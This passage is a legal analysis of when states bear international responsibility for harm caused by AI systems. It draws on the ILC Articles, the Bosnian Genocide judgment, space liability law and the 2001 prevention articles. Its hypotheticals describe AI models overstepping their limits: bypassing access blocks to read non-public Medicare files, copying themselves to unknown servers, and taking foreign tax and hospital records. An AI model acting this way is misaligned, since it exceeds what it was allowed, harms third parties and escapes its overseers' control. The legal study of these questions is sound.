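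Spain had given a practical reason for such a rule in 1898. Without it, it would usually be impossible to prove whether an official had acted on orders, and governments could disown any act that turned out badly. The reasoning applies well to AI, since the instructions an agency gave a system may be in files that only the agency can open.

The rule does not cover an official who commits a crime unrelated to the job, because that official is acting privately. The same would be true of a civil servant who ran an AI agent at home to steal from a foreign bank. The Commission quotes a tribunal's test, which is whether the people concerned were "cloaked with governmental authority". If the misconduct keeps happening, the injured state may be able to avoid arguing over whether it was official or private, because the government should have known of it and stopped it.

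For an AI company, Article 7 matters only if Article 5 already applies. Suppose the ministry told the company that decides visa applications not to consult foreign databases, but the company's system did so anyway to check an applicant's history. The search would still be attributable to the state because the company was exercising its public powers.

The rule about disobedient officials can still apply when a company acts through an autonomous system, even though nobody can appoint or dismiss the system. Kyyrönen (2015), in *Machines Making Decisions*, concluded that conduct is always attributed through humans, and that an autonomous system cannot exceed its authority in the legal sense. This is consistent with the articles, which deal with people and bodies, but it does not help the state much. The company was using the system to do its official work, even when the system went beyond its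 settings.

Nayak and colleagues likewise argue that it does not matter whether a human or a machine carried out an organ's individual action. However, their proposed treaty text for state cyber weapons would excuse a state if its system had met a threshold for human control and the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. A state has no such excuse when a soldier disobeys orders, so the proposal would treat the state more leniently for an escaped weapon than for a disobedient soldier.

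### Article 8: instructions, direction or control

Most AI companies are neither state organs nor holders of public powers, so an injured state that wants to attribute their conduct to another state will usually turn to Article 8. It covers people who are in fact acting on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough. The work does not have to be governmental, so gathering prices for a trade ministry could qualify.

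The instructions, direction or control must relate to the very conduct the injured state complains of. For direction or control, the Commission says the state must have directed or controlled the specific operation, and the conduct must have been an integral part of it. The Commission excludes conduct that was only incidentally connected with the operation and "escaped from the State's direction or control".

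**State ownership** does not meet this test by itself, even if the state owns the whole company. International law generally treats companies as separate from their owners, unless the corporate form is a device for fraud or evasion. The Commission contrasts decisions of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which heard disputes that followed the Iranian revolution. In one case, a state-owned oil company's seizure of property was not attributed to Iran because nobody proved that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure. Conduct was attributed to the state where the evidence showed that it had used its ownership or control of a company to achieve a particular result. A public investment fund's large stake in an AI company would therefore not be enough to make the company's conduct the state's own, but an instruction from the fund to the board to have the company's AI agents target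 a foreign ministry would be.

Similarly, a government's purchase of a million chatbot subscriptions has no connection with what the company's unreleased models do in testing. A procurement contract becomes relevant when the company performs a task for the government and the harm arises from that task.

**A government order to build a system** is a closer link, but it mainly makes the building attributable to the state, and the injured state normally complains about something the system did later. Much would depend on the order's terms for testing. If officials required the company to try the system on live foreign networks, the resulting intrusions happened on their instructions. If they asked for a finished product and left the testing to the company, the state could say that it never instructed anyone to do the harmful act. The injured state could answer that nobody can build such a system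 without testing it, and that the escape was a normal hazard of the work the government ordered. That argument is reasonable, but no judgment discussed here settles it.

A government's own decisions when developing or buying an AI system can also be wrongful. Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that a state is responsible if it fails to ensure that military AI is developed in compliance with its international obligations, and that this applies when it develops or buys a system as well as when it uses one. Boutin considers many of the arguments relevant to AI outside the armed forces. An injured state making this claim does not have to rely on Article 8, because it is complaining about what officials ordered or bought, but it must identify an obligation that required them to take more care.

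### When a contractor goes beyond its instructions

Article 7 does not apply to private contractors who act on a state's instructions. For them, the Commission asks whether their unauthorized conduct was incidental to their mission or clearly outside it. Generally, a state that gives lawful instructions to people outside its organs does not bear the risk that they will carry out those instructions unlawfully.

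The Medicare intrusion is a useful example with one fact changed. Suppose the American health department had wanted the figures on medicine spending, and the model had got round the same blocks to reach the same non-public files.

If the department's own staff had been running the model, the intrusion would be attributable to the United States. The staff would have been doing their official work, and an instruction to use only public sources would not change that.

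If the department had hired OpenAI to do the research, Australia would have to argue that the intrusion was incidental to the mission. It could say the model was looking for what the department wanted and broke in only because the portal kept blocking it. The United States would reply that the department had asked for public figures, and that reading non-public files went clearly beyond this. The United States would probably have the better argument, because the instructions were lawful and the Commission's general statement about risk supports its position. Australia's case would be stronger if the department had told the company to get the figures by any means necessary.

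The result changes again if officials had effective control of the operation. According to the Commission, the conduct is then attributable to the state even if someone ignored particular instructions. If an official had approved each stage of the research, watched the model's actions as they happened and had the power to stop it, the United States could not avoid attribution by producing an email that told the company to stay off restricted pages.

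This is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of conduct that has escaped from the state's control, at least for an AI system. A plausible reading is that disobedience alone does not end the state's control, but losing the ability to direct or stop the system may. If the model bypassed a block while an official watched, the state still had control. If it copied itself to a server nobody knew about and caused harm from there a month later, the state would have a stronger argument that it had lost control, and a claim against it might have to rest on its failure to prevent the escape.

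A drawback of such a rule is that the less able a government was to contain the system it had commissioned, the more easily it could disown what the system did. An injured state could reply that releasing the system was part of the controlled operation and that the later harm resulted from it. Whether this argument succeeds depends on how closely the later harm was connected with what the officials were doing.

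Nayak and colleagues seem to oversimplify when they say that autonomy does not affect the analysis under Article 8 any more than under Article 4. Article 8 concerns a "person or group of persons", so an injured state has to show that the government instructed or controlled the people who ran the system. If the system then does something those people neither wanted nor expected, the government's control over them does not automatically mean it controlled what the system did.

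A government may therefore face less legal risk if it hires a company to run an AI system than if its own officials run it, although the foreign victim suffers the same harm. The justification is that a contractor, unlike an official, acts on its own account. This is less convincing where the contractor only runs the system as the government directs, and courts can respond by examining who actually controlled the operation.

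### Article 11: conduct that the state adopts

Under Article 11, private conduct becomes the state's act to the extent that the state later "acknowledges and adopts" it as its own. The other articles mostly concern the relationship between the state and the private party at the time of the act.

The Tehran judgment is the main example of a state adopting private conduct, but the Commission limited how far it extends. The judges had used words such as "approval" and "endorsement", which were enough in that case because Iran also decided to continue the occupation. Governments often approve of what private people have done without accepting responsibility for it, so the Commission requires more than verbal approval or an admission that the event took place. The state must adopt the conduct clearly and unequivocally, though it can do so through its actions as well as its words.

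A minister's praise for a company that embarrassed a rival government would not normally amount to adopting the company's intrusion as the state's own. But a government can adopt conduct that it tried to prevent and deeply regrets, if it clearly intends to accept responsibility. Officials who apologise for an AI company's intrusion therefore have reason to make clear whether they are saying that they are sorry it happened or that their country did it.

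An escaped AI system may keep running for weeks, and the host state's legal position could change in that time. Suppose that a company's system has installed itself in a commercial data centre and is copying files from a foreign tax office. The host government learns of this and does nothing. Its inaction may breach a duty to stop the harm, if it owes one, but the copying is still private conduct, because tolerating it does not alone amount to adopting it as the state's own.

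Now suppose the government tells the data centre to leave the system running because the tax files are useful. This is close to what Iran did when it kept the hostages to pressure Washington. The government has approved the situation and decided to continue it for its own purposes, so from then on the copying is attributable to it. If officials also start choosing which files the system should take, the injured state can rely on Article 8 as well.

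A government that gives no order but quietly reads the stolen files falls between these cases. When its officials read the files, that is an act of the state under Article 4. It is less clear that the state has adopted the theft, because a government can take advantage of an act without adopting it. The injured state would look for signs that the inaction was a choice. In Tehran, Khomeini's refusal to tell the militants to leave the American embassy was more significant because he told those in the Iraqi consulate to leave. It would similarly suggest a choice if a government immediately shut down an escaped system attacking an ally but left alone one attacking a rival.

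Adoption can also help where the injured state suspects secret instructions but cannot prove them. In 1960 a group of Israelis captured the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Buenos Aires and took him to Israel, which put him on trial. Israel's foreign minister called the captors a "volunteer group". The Commission observes that if they were in fact acting for Israel, Article 8 was the proper basis for attribution, but that later adoption can resolve doubts about whether they were. If a government denied commissioning an AI intrusion but then openly used the results as its own intelligence work, the injured state might not need to find the original order.

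How far back the adoption reaches did not matter much in Tehran, since Iran had failed to protect the embassy and so was already responsible for the first days. In an AI case it could matter a lot, because the government may have known nothing when the system first got in, and so may have breached no duty at that point. The Commission saw good reason to give adoption retroactive effect where it is unequivocal and unqualified. It cited an arbitration in which Greece was held liable for a breach that Crete had begun while still an autonomous territory of the Ottoman Empire, partly because Greece had endorsed and continued the breach. But a state may adopt only part of the conduct. A government that took over a running system and expressly condemned the original break-in could argue that it was responsible only for what came later.

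After conduct is attributed to a state under Article 11, breach must still be established, and the Commission assesses the conduct against the adopting state's obligations. International law may not have regulated what the company did while acting alone, but the state's duties to other countries apply to that conduct once the state adopts it as its own.

### Article 16: aid to another state

Article 16 concerns a state that helps another state commit a wrong. It does not cover help to a private company, so an injured state cannot use it against a government that gave an AI laboratory cheap electricity. It could be relevant if one country's government used an AI system against a second country while the system ran on servers in a third.

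The state with the servers would be responsible only if it knew the circumstances that made the act wrongful, meant to facilitate it, and would itself have breached an obligation by doing the same thing. Its help must have contributed significantly to the act but need not have been essential. The Commission adds that a state giving aid does not normally assume the risk that the recipient will misuse it. Simply hosting a foreign government's computing work in the ordinary way would therefore not be enough. The conditions could be met if officials knew that an attack was under way and deliberately gave it more computing power.

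The assisting state is responsible for its own assistance, and does not necessarily have to compensate the victim for everything the other state did. The International Court of Justice also will not decide a claim if it would first have to rule on whether an absent state acted lawfully, unless that state consents. An injured state with a good complaint against the state that hosted the servers might therefore be unable to bring it before the Court, because the state that launched the attack has not consented.

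## 2007: the Bosnian Genocide judgment on control and on failure to prevent

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia, and killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims. Serbia had supported these forces for years with money and military aid. Bosnia had already sued Serbia in 1993. *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007) describes the lawsuit as the first case between two states under the Genocide Convention.

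The International Court of Justice (2007) gave judgment fourteen years later. It held that the killings were genocide and that they were not Serbia's act, but that Serbia had broken its own duty to prevent them. The same facts therefore went through both routes to responsibility and came out differently. (The country's name in 1995 was the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, and Serbia later took over its obligations.)

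The judges dealt with attribution first. A state that took part in a genocide cannot have met its duty to prevent it, so they needed to consider prevention only if they did not attribute the genocide to the state.

### Organs, dependence and control

Bosnia argued that officers of the Bosnian Serb army, including its commander Ratko Mladić, were legally officers of the Serbian side. Serbia paid some of their salaries, and an office in Belgrade had handled Mladić's promotion in 1994. The Court held that pay did not make them Serbian state organs. The president of Republika Srpska, the Bosnian Serbs' self-declared state, had appointed them to their commands, and the judges assumed that they also took their orders from Republika Srpska. By the same reasoning, a government grant that pays researchers' salaries at an AI company would not make the researchers state organs if the company appoints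 them and tells them what to do.

Bosnia next argued that the Bosnian Serb army was in fact an organ of Serbia, whatever its formal status. The Court accepted that a group's acts are the state's acts if the group acts in "complete dependence" on the state and is merely its instrument. Without this rule, a state could avoid responsibility by working through bodies whose independence was fictitious. But the Court called such cases exceptional and found that this was not one of them. The Bosnian Serbs could not have carried out their most important operations without Serbian support, but they had disagreed with the Serbian authorities about strategy, which showed a "qualified, but real, margin of independence".

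A record of an AI company's managers refusing a ministry's request would therefore be good evidence against complete dependence. But if the injured state proved complete dependence, it would not have to show that officials ordered the intrusion or even knew about it, because everything the company did in that capacity would be the state's act.

The Court then considered whether Serbia had instructed, directed or controlled the killers. A state is responsible on this basis because its own officials gave the orders or exercised the control. The Court kept the effective control test from the Nicaragua case and applied it to each operation in which violations occurred.

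Bosnia objected that genocide consists of many separate acts, so control over the campaign as a whole should be enough. The Court answered that the rules of attribution are the same for every kind of wrong unless a special rule clearly provides otherwise. An injured state would probably get the same answer if it argued that AI was too new or too dangerous for the ordinary test.

Two reports from 2002 helped Serbia. The Netherlands Institute for War Documentation concluded that Belgrade knew of the planned attack on Srebrenica, but it found no evidence that Yugoslav soldiers or security agents helped prepare the executions. The CIA found signs that Yugoslav forces may have contributed to the battle, but no similar evidence that they took part in the massacres. The Court concluded that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided on the killings without Serbian instructions or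 control, so it did not attribute the massacre to Serbia despite Belgrade's knowledge of the attack.

The judges found by thirteen votes to two that Serbia had not committed genocide. They also rejected complicity, by eleven votes to four, treating it much like aid to another state under Article 16. Some of the resources used in the killings came from Serbian aid, but Bosnia had not conclusively shown that Serbia's leaders knew of the genocidal plan when they gave the aid.

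Vice-President Al-Khasawneh, who dissented on both points, thought the majority had made proof too difficult. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), he said that the judges should have requested the papers of Serbia's defence council and, if Serbia refused, relied more freely on other evidence. After the 2007 judgment, a state injured by an AI system would be unwise to count on the court to obtain the system's logs.

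### Overall control and its critics

Bosnia had good reason to rely on overall control, because the Yugoslavia tribunal had adopted this looser test in the Tadić case and applied it to the same Bosnian Serb forces.

The Court rejected the overall control test for several reasons. The tribunal had not needed to rule on state responsibility. Overall control may be a suitable test of whether a war is international, but a state's involvement in a war is a different question from its responsibility for a specific act during that war, and the two do not logically require the same test. The Court's main objection was that a state is responsible only for its own conduct, and overall control stretched the connection between that conduct and the state's responsibility "almost to breaking point".

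Antonio Cassese, who had been one of the judges in Tadić, argued in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment* (2007) that the Court's reasoning was circular. The Court had announced the effective control test in 1986 without citing any state practice, the International Law Commission had relied on that judgment, and the Court now relied on both the Commission and its own earlier judgment. Cassese also thought that the test let states use armed groups to harm other states and then disown what the groups did.

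In Cassese's view, practice supports a different test for each kind of actor. A state is responsible for the acts of private individuals only if it gave them specific instructions or publicly approved the act afterwards, but overall control is enough for organised, hierarchical groups such as militias. One of his examples is that the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for the acts of the authorities in northern Cyprus without asking whether Turkey controlled those acts in detail.

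Marko Milanović argued in 2006 that these cases do not support overall control, and that the European cases were about a state's jurisdiction rather than attribution. Cassese replied that the European judges had to decide whose violations these were in order to settle jurisdiction, but he conceded that they had looked at Turkey's control over the area rather than over the local authorities, which weakens those cases as support for overall control. The complaint that the International Court of Justice cited almost no state practice is harder to answer. Even so, an injured state would have to persuade the Court to abandon a test it has used in two major cases.

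This debate matters less for AI companies than one might expect. As Cassese explains the looser "overall control" test, a state must both support a group systematically and help plan or coordinate its operations. Al-Khasawneh favoured that test partly because Serbia and the Bosnian Serbs shared an ethnicity and the aim of committing international crimes. Most private AI laboratories do not work with a government in the way Cassese describes, and a government shares no such aim with a company whose model unexpectedly breaks out of a test.

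### The duty to prevent

Article I of the Genocide Convention requires states to prevent genocide as well as punish it. The International Court of Justice held, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had violated the duty to prevent.

A state's duty to act arises when it learns of a serious risk of genocide, or "should normally have learned" of it. The duty therefore also covers a government that carelessly failed to learn of the risk, a case Corfu Channel did not settle. Complicity requires greater knowledge, because the state must know that genocide is about to happen or has begun.

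Bosnia had not proved that anyone told Serbia's leaders of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica, but those leaders knew of the deep hatred in the region. On 14 July 1995, during the killings, the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, told Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, that he was seriously concerned and pressed him to get aid workers and the Red Cross access to the people of Srebrenica. An American general, Wesley Clark, later testified that Milošević said he had warned the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, "not to do this". Milošević denied saying so. The Court concluded that the serious risk of genocide must have been clear to Serbia's leaders.

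This was still a risk from a particular army in a particular place, so the judgment helps an injured state less when officials know only that advanced models sometimes misbehave.

What a state must do to prevent genocide depends on how far it can influence the people who may commit it. The judges mentioned the state's distance from the events, its political and other links with those people, and the limits that international law places on its actions. Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other party to the Genocide Convention did.

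The state where an AI company has its seat will often have more influence over it than a state where it only rents servers. Neither state has to break into a data centre in another country, because the duty to prevent never requires a state to act unlawfully.

The duty to prevent genocide is one of conduct because no state can guarantee that it will stop others from committing genocide. A state must use all means reasonably available, and it is responsible if it manifestly fails to take measures within its power that might have helped prevent the genocide.

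Serbia claimed to be powerless, which the Court found hard to reconcile with its known influence, and it had not shown that it did anything to prevent the genocide. The judges therefore did not have to decide how much effort would have been enough. Governments are most likely to argue about that question in AI cases, because a host state will usually be able to point to some law, some inspections or a letter to the company.

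Bosnia did not need to prove that Serbian efforts would have prevented the genocide, and proof that they would have failed would not have been a defence. The Court noted that this is generally difficult to prove. It added that several states might together have prevented a genocide that none of them could have prevented alone. Otherwise, each state could excuse its inaction by showing that it could not have succeeded alone.

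A state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide actually happens, so a state that ignores a serious risk commits no breach if no genocide follows. The judges took this rule from Article 14 of the ILC Articles, under which a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event occurs. The duty itself begins earlier, since it would be useless if it began only with the killing.

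If states had a similar duty for AI, a government could tolerate a reckless laboratory for years without breaching it, as long as no harm occurred abroad. A treaty could change this by making the precautions themselves compulsory. A state that had promised to inspect laboratories would breach the treaty by failing to do so, even if no model ever escaped.

### Breach without compensation

The Court found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide, but it awarded Bosnia no compensation for that failure. Compensation required a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between Serbia's failure and the harm. To find that link, the Court had to be sufficiently certain that the genocide would not have happened if Serbia had done its duty. Serbia had significant means of influencing Mladić and the other leaders, but nobody had shown that those means would have been enough to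 prevent the genocide.

Whether proper efforts would have worked did not affect the finding of breach, but it determined whether Serbia owed compensation, because a court judges a breach by what the state did and awards compensation only for harm the breach caused. By thirteen votes to two, the Court held that declaring Serbia in violation of the convention was appropriate satisfaction. It also declined to order guarantees that Serbia would not repeat the violation.

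In the Corfu Channel case, by contrast, the Court ordered Albania to pay compensation. The Court did not explain the difference in its 2007 judgment, but the reason may be that the warships would very probably have stopped if the Albanians had told them about the mines, whereas Mladić might have ignored Milošević.

### What this would mean for a failure to regulate an AI company

Suppose a host state owes a duty like Serbia's, and its officials know that a company's models have repeatedly bypassed access controls in tests. The officials have the power to intervene but do nothing, and a later model gets into a foreign hospital's records. The injured state could establish a breach by proving that the risk was serious and that the host state had powers to act but didn't use them. To get compensation, it would also have to name a measure the host state should have taken and show that this measure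 would have prevented the intrusion.

How hard it is to link the harm to the host state's failure depends on which measure the state failed to take. If officials could have ordered the company to test its models without an internet connection, the link is fairly clear, because a disconnected model could not have reached the hospital. If the complaint is that the host state had no law on reporting incidents, the injured state has to show that the company would have filed a report, that officials would have read it in time, and that they would then have acted effectively. It would be harder still to show that one intrusion happened because the government spent too little on its regulator.

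If officials could have had the servers switched off on the day they learned of a system, but it went on copying files for another month, the injured state can more easily link their inaction to the later copying than to the original break-in.

The injured state would also have an advantage that Bosnia lacked, because experts could run the same model on the same task many times, with and without the missing safeguard. If the model broke in on 60 of 100 runs without the safeguard and on 2 of 100 with it, that would be far better evidence than anyone could have about what Mladić would have done. But the experts would need the original model and test settings, which the company might refuse to provide or might no longer have.

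Results like these would also raise a legal difficulty, because the Court did not say what probability amounts to a sufficient degree of certainty. It also did not award Bosnia partial compensation for the chance that Serbian pressure might have saved some of the victims. If a safeguard would have stopped only half of such intrusions, the injured state might therefore receive no compensation, even though the host state's failure had doubled the danger.

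If several states hosted the system, each might argue that it would have moved to servers in another country anyway. Under the judgment, they cannot use this argument as a defence to breach, but they can still use it against a claim for compensation. The injured state could therefore win a declaration against each of them and receive no payment from any. The case had only one respondent, and the judges did not address this possibility.

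A host state may therefore lose little by breaching its duty to prevent harm when nobody can be sure that prevention would have worked. A declaration that the state broke international law would embarrass its government, but it would not compensate a hospital that had to replace its computer system.

### How far the judgment reaches

The International Court of Justice listed other treaties that require states to prevent certain acts, including torture, terrorist bombings and attacks on diplomats, and said that the content of the duty varies with each treaty's wording and the acts it covers. It did not claim to lay down principles for all such duties, and it left open whether states have a general obligation to prevent others from acting contrary to international law.

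No treaty creates a comparable duty for AI systems. An injured state would first have to find the duty elsewhere, most obviously in the principle from Corfu Channel that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of others. It could then use the 2007 judgment to help explain what the duty requires.

A state breaches a duty of prevention only when the event occurs, and it compensates only for harm its breach caused. The Court took both rules from the general law of state responsibility, so they are easier to apply to AI systems. The idea that a state must act wherever it has influence, even outside its territory, is harder to apply because it is much more closely tied to the Genocide Convention.

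Some judges thought this went too far, even for genocide. According to the International Court of Justice's summary, Judge Tomka would have limited the duty abroad to places where a state exercises jurisdiction and to people whose activities it controls. Judge Skotnikov would have limited it to territory under the state's jurisdiction or control, and called the majority's version "hardly measurable at all in legal terms". Given these objections, a court is unlikely to require every state with some influence over an AI company to prevent that company's models from stealing data. But the objections would not much help the most obvious host state, because the company and its staff are on its territory and subject to its laws.

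Skotnikov also believed that, within that territory, the duty was one of result, so the state was responsible if genocide occurred there, however hard it had tried to prevent it. Applied to AI, this rule would come close to strict liability. The majority held the opposite, so an injured state should not build its case on his view.

Serbia was also in an unusually weak position because the Court had already ordered it, in 1993, to ensure that armed groups under its influence did not commit genocide. The judges treated this order as legally separate from the duty to prevent genocide, but said they could not ignore it when assessing Serbia's conduct. By thirteen votes to two, they found that Serbia had violated the order as well. Judges Shi and Koroma supported the finding on prevention but would have preferred to base it on UN Security Council resolutions that had identified the danger at Srebrenica.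 A government that hosts an AI company will not usually have received any such order or resolution. A written warning from another state, naming the system and the danger, would somewhat strengthen the injured state's position, though it would not have the same legal force.

### Due diligence as a general rule of responsibility

On the conventional view, due diligence belongs to the primary rules, as the amount of care that a particular obligation requires. In *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021) argues that it could also be a secondary rule, part of the general law of responsibility, and so help determine when states are responsible for the conduct of private actors. An injured state would then have less need to find a particular duty.

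The International Law Commission wrote several of the ILC Articles by generalizing from primary rules. It also considered due diligence while preparing the Articles, but left it out of the final text. Mackenzie-Gray Scott thinks lawyers could now use the same method to create a general rule from trends in international and domestic law.

A court deciding an AI case today could not rely on this proposal as existing law. Mackenzie-Gray Scott accepts that the ILC Articles contain no such provision and offers the proposal as a direction for future practice.

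The idea itself also has a problem. A state can only take care to avoid something in particular, so a rule that requires governments to be diligent about private AI systems would still need a primary rule to specify which harms they must guard against. Supporters could answer that these might be the harms the state is already obliged not to cause itself. If the United States may not break into an Australian government portal, for example, it would also have to take reasonable care that American companies do not. That would be workable, but it is very close to the general duty to prevent that the Court left undecided in 2007, and states that do not want such a duty are unlikely to accept this rule either.

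If a careless state were responsible only for its own omission, the injured state would still have to prove that proper care would have prevented the harm, as Bosnia had to. If carelessness instead made the private company's act the state's own, this problem would largely disappear, and the state could owe compensation for the whole intrusion. But a government that neglected to inspect a laboratory would then answer for the break-in as if its own officials had carried it out. This would extend responsibility further than overall control, which at least requires the state to have helped plan the group's activities, and which the Court had already rejected for going too far.

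## 1972 to 2026: duties and liability for dangerous private industry

The International Court of Justice has been careful not to hold states responsible for private conduct they did not control. But states have accepted that responsibility by treaty for one industry, spaceflight. A government is responsible for what its companies do in outer space, and it must pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was careless.

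Chemicals, mining and other dangerous industries come under a weaker general rule. The host state must regulate them with proper care, but it does not have to guarantee that they cause no harm. No treaty makes states liable for AI the way space law makes them liable for rockets, so an injured state must rely on the general rule and on arguments for extending it.

### Space law and Cosmos 954

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 settled a disagreement between the superpowers over private companies in space. According to von der Dunk's *The Origins of Authorisation* (2011), the Soviet Union opposed any private activity there on communist grounds, while the United States wanted to leave room for companies. The treaty allowed private activity, but under Article VI (National Security Archive copy) states "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", including those of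 "non-governmental entities", which they must authorise and continuously supervise. On the usual reading, an injured state does not have to show that the government instructed or controlled the company.

A second treaty, the United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971), which states signed in 1972, covers compensation. A "launching State" is one that launches an object or procures its launch, or whose territory or facility is used for the launch. It is "absolutely liable" for damage on the surface of the Earth or to aircraft in flight. This is the strongest form of strict liability, and the injured state has to prove only the damage and its cause. If there are several launching states, the injured state can demand the whole sum from any of them and leave them to divide it among themselves. A launching state can reduce what it owes by showing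 that the claimant's side caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence.

The injured state presents its claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year, and does not have to go through the other country's courts first. If negotiations fail, either side can have a three-member commission set up, but its decision is binding only if both have agreed to that.

Canada made the only known claim by one state against another for damage from a space object. Its statement of claim appears in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), on the website of JAXA, the Japanese space agency. On 24 January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over Canada. Searchers found debris in the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some lethally.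 The Soviet Union had not warned Canada. Later on the day of the breakup, the Soviet ambassador explained that the Soviet Union had thought some parts might fall near the Aleutian Islands.

The search and clean-up lasted until October and cost almost C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, which covered only the extra costs and left out what it would have spent on the same staff and equipment anyway (Schwartz and Berlin 1982, *After the Fall*). Canada argued that radioactive debris had damaged property by making land unfit for use, and that Canada had a duty to clean up to prevent further harm. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without expressly acknowledging liability, and no commission ruled on Canada's arguments.

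Two of those arguments went beyond the treaties and would be useful against the host state of an AI company. Canada said that the satellite's entry violated Canadian sovereignty whether or not it caused harm. Schwartz and Berlin thought the case for damages on that ground "extremely weak", partly because the precedents on pollution mostly concern serious injury. Canada also said that absolute liability had become a general principle of law for activities with a high degree of risk. If so, an injured state could try to apply it to AI without a new treaty. But Canada settled for half its claim, with no admission of liability, which is poor evidence for such a principle.

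The satellite belonged to the Soviet state, so the case did not test the rule about private companies. A closer case arose in May 2023, when debris fell on western Uganda. Ugandan investigators concluded that it most likely belonged to the American company SpaceX, but Uganda had never joined the Liability Convention. McGill University's *Space Object Liability Beyond the Space Treaties* explains that Uganda would have to rely on the Outer Space Treaty, general international law or American courts, and that under general international law it might well have to prove fault.

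Under a similar convention for AI, an injured state would not have to show that the host state controlled the company, or that better regulation would have prevented the intrusion. If the company had its seat in one country and its servers in another, the injured state could collect compensation from either country.

But such a convention would be harder to write for AI than it was for space. A rocket leaves from a known place, and governments tell the United Nations what they have launched. An AI model can leave a country as a file, and someone abroad may retrain it before it does any harm. A similar problem already exists in orbit, where a claimant must prove fault. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Limits of Liability* (2026) asks how a state could trace damage back to another state's satellite among millions of pieces of debris.

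The definition of damage would also need changing. The Liability Convention covers death, injury, impaired health, and loss of or damage to property. Reading confidential files, as the model did in the Medicare intrusion, does not damage property in any ordinary sense.

### Chernobyl and the Rhine

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Malone's *The Chernobyl Accident* calls it the worst accident in the history of nuclear energy. Fallout reached much of Europe, where governments restricted the sale of food. The Soviet Union announced the accident only two days later, after Swedish monitoring stations had detected the radiation. No state brought a formal claim, although attribution would have been easy because the Soviet state itself ran the plant.

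Governments had practical reasons not to claim compensation from the Soviet Union after Chernobyl. The Soviet Union had not joined the treaties on nuclear liability, and several of the affected states had reactors themselves and may not have wanted to set a precedent. States also drop good claims for political reasons, so their silence does not prove that the Soviet Union owed nothing. But it is hard to argue that customary law requires states to pay for harm from very dangerous activities even when they are not at fault, given that no state formally demanded payment after the worst nuclear accident in history. Any government facing a strict liability claim over an AI system would cite the absence of claims after Chernobyl.

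States did agree quickly on a more modest duty. Five months after the explosion they adopted a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents.

The Sandoz fire of November 1986 is a better comparison for AI because a private company caused it. The fire, at a warehouse near Basel, sent chemicals into the Rhine, and Germany complained to Switzerland. The Swiss government acknowledged responsibility for a lack of due diligence because it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry adequately. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) cite this as an example of the general standard of due diligence.

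### The 2001 articles on prevention

The Commission completed these prevention articles in the same year as the ILC Articles on state responsibility. Unlike those Articles, they contain primary rules, which set out what a host state must do before any harm occurs when an activity is lawful but dangerous. They are not binding in themselves. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the Commission's work on them, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly took note of them. The United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, a page last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them. An injured state can rely on them only so far as they reflect customary law, which is easier to show for the basic duty of care than for the detailed procedures.

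They apply to activities that carry a risk of "significant" harm to people, property or the environment in another state. Significant harm must be more than detectable and objectively measurable, but it need not be serious. The Commission considers an accident's probability and size together, so a small chance of disaster can count as much as a large chance of ordinary damage. This approach would suit a government worried about a rare but very destructive AI failure.

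Risk here is judged by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so a company's belief that its work was safe is no defence. The knowledge requirement is met if the host state knew or should have known that the activity carried a risk of significant harm, even if it did not know about the particular accident. This standard helps an injured state much more than Corfu Channel, where Albania's responsibility rested on its knowledge of one minefield.

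The host state does not bear the risk of consequences that nobody could foresee, but it must keep trying to find out which activities are dangerous. An activity that looked safe at first can come under the articles later, for example when scientists discover a weakness in a material. By analogy, a government might fairly say that nobody expected the first model to break out of a certain kind of test, but it could hardly say so about the fifth. It also could not protect itself by choosing not to investigate.

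The main duties follow the order in which a government would deal with a proposed factory:

- The company needs the state's authorisation before it starts, and again before any major change.
- The decision must rest on an assessment of possible harm abroad.
- If the assessment shows a risk, the host state must notify the states likely to suffer harm and normally wait up to six months for their response.
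- It must consult them about precautions if they ask, though they have no right to veto the project.

In an emergency, the host state must notify the states likely to be affected without delay. It may hold back information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, but must still cooperate in good faith.

Notification would be the hardest step to apply to AI. A government can work out who lives downwind of a smelter, but a model with internet access could reach a server in almost any country, so the host state would have to notify nearly every country or none. A public report on the model's dangers might be a sensible substitute, but the articles do not provide for one.

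The Commission expected states to regulate private plants and enforce the rules, not to run the plants themselves. The care required rises with the danger, and it may also rise over time, because a state has to keep up with new technology. The Commission expected more of a rich state with a capable administration than of a poor one, but every government must do at least some monitoring of hazardous activities on its territory.

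The Commission treated territorial jurisdiction as dominant, which matters when several states could be the host. The state where the activity takes place must normally comply even if another state also has authority over the company. If their jurisdictions overlap, each must comply, and they must act jointly where appropriate. The emphasis on territory may put more of the burden on the country with the data centre than the influence-based reasoning of the Bosnian Genocide judgment would. But if engineers in one country run a test on servers in another, the activity arguably takes place in both.

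### Whether the prevention articles cover software

The articles cover only harm that activities cause "through their physical consequences". The Commission added this condition to keep the subject manageable, in particular by excluding the effects of monetary and social policy. Without it, a country that raised interest rates might have had to consult the countries whose exports suffered.

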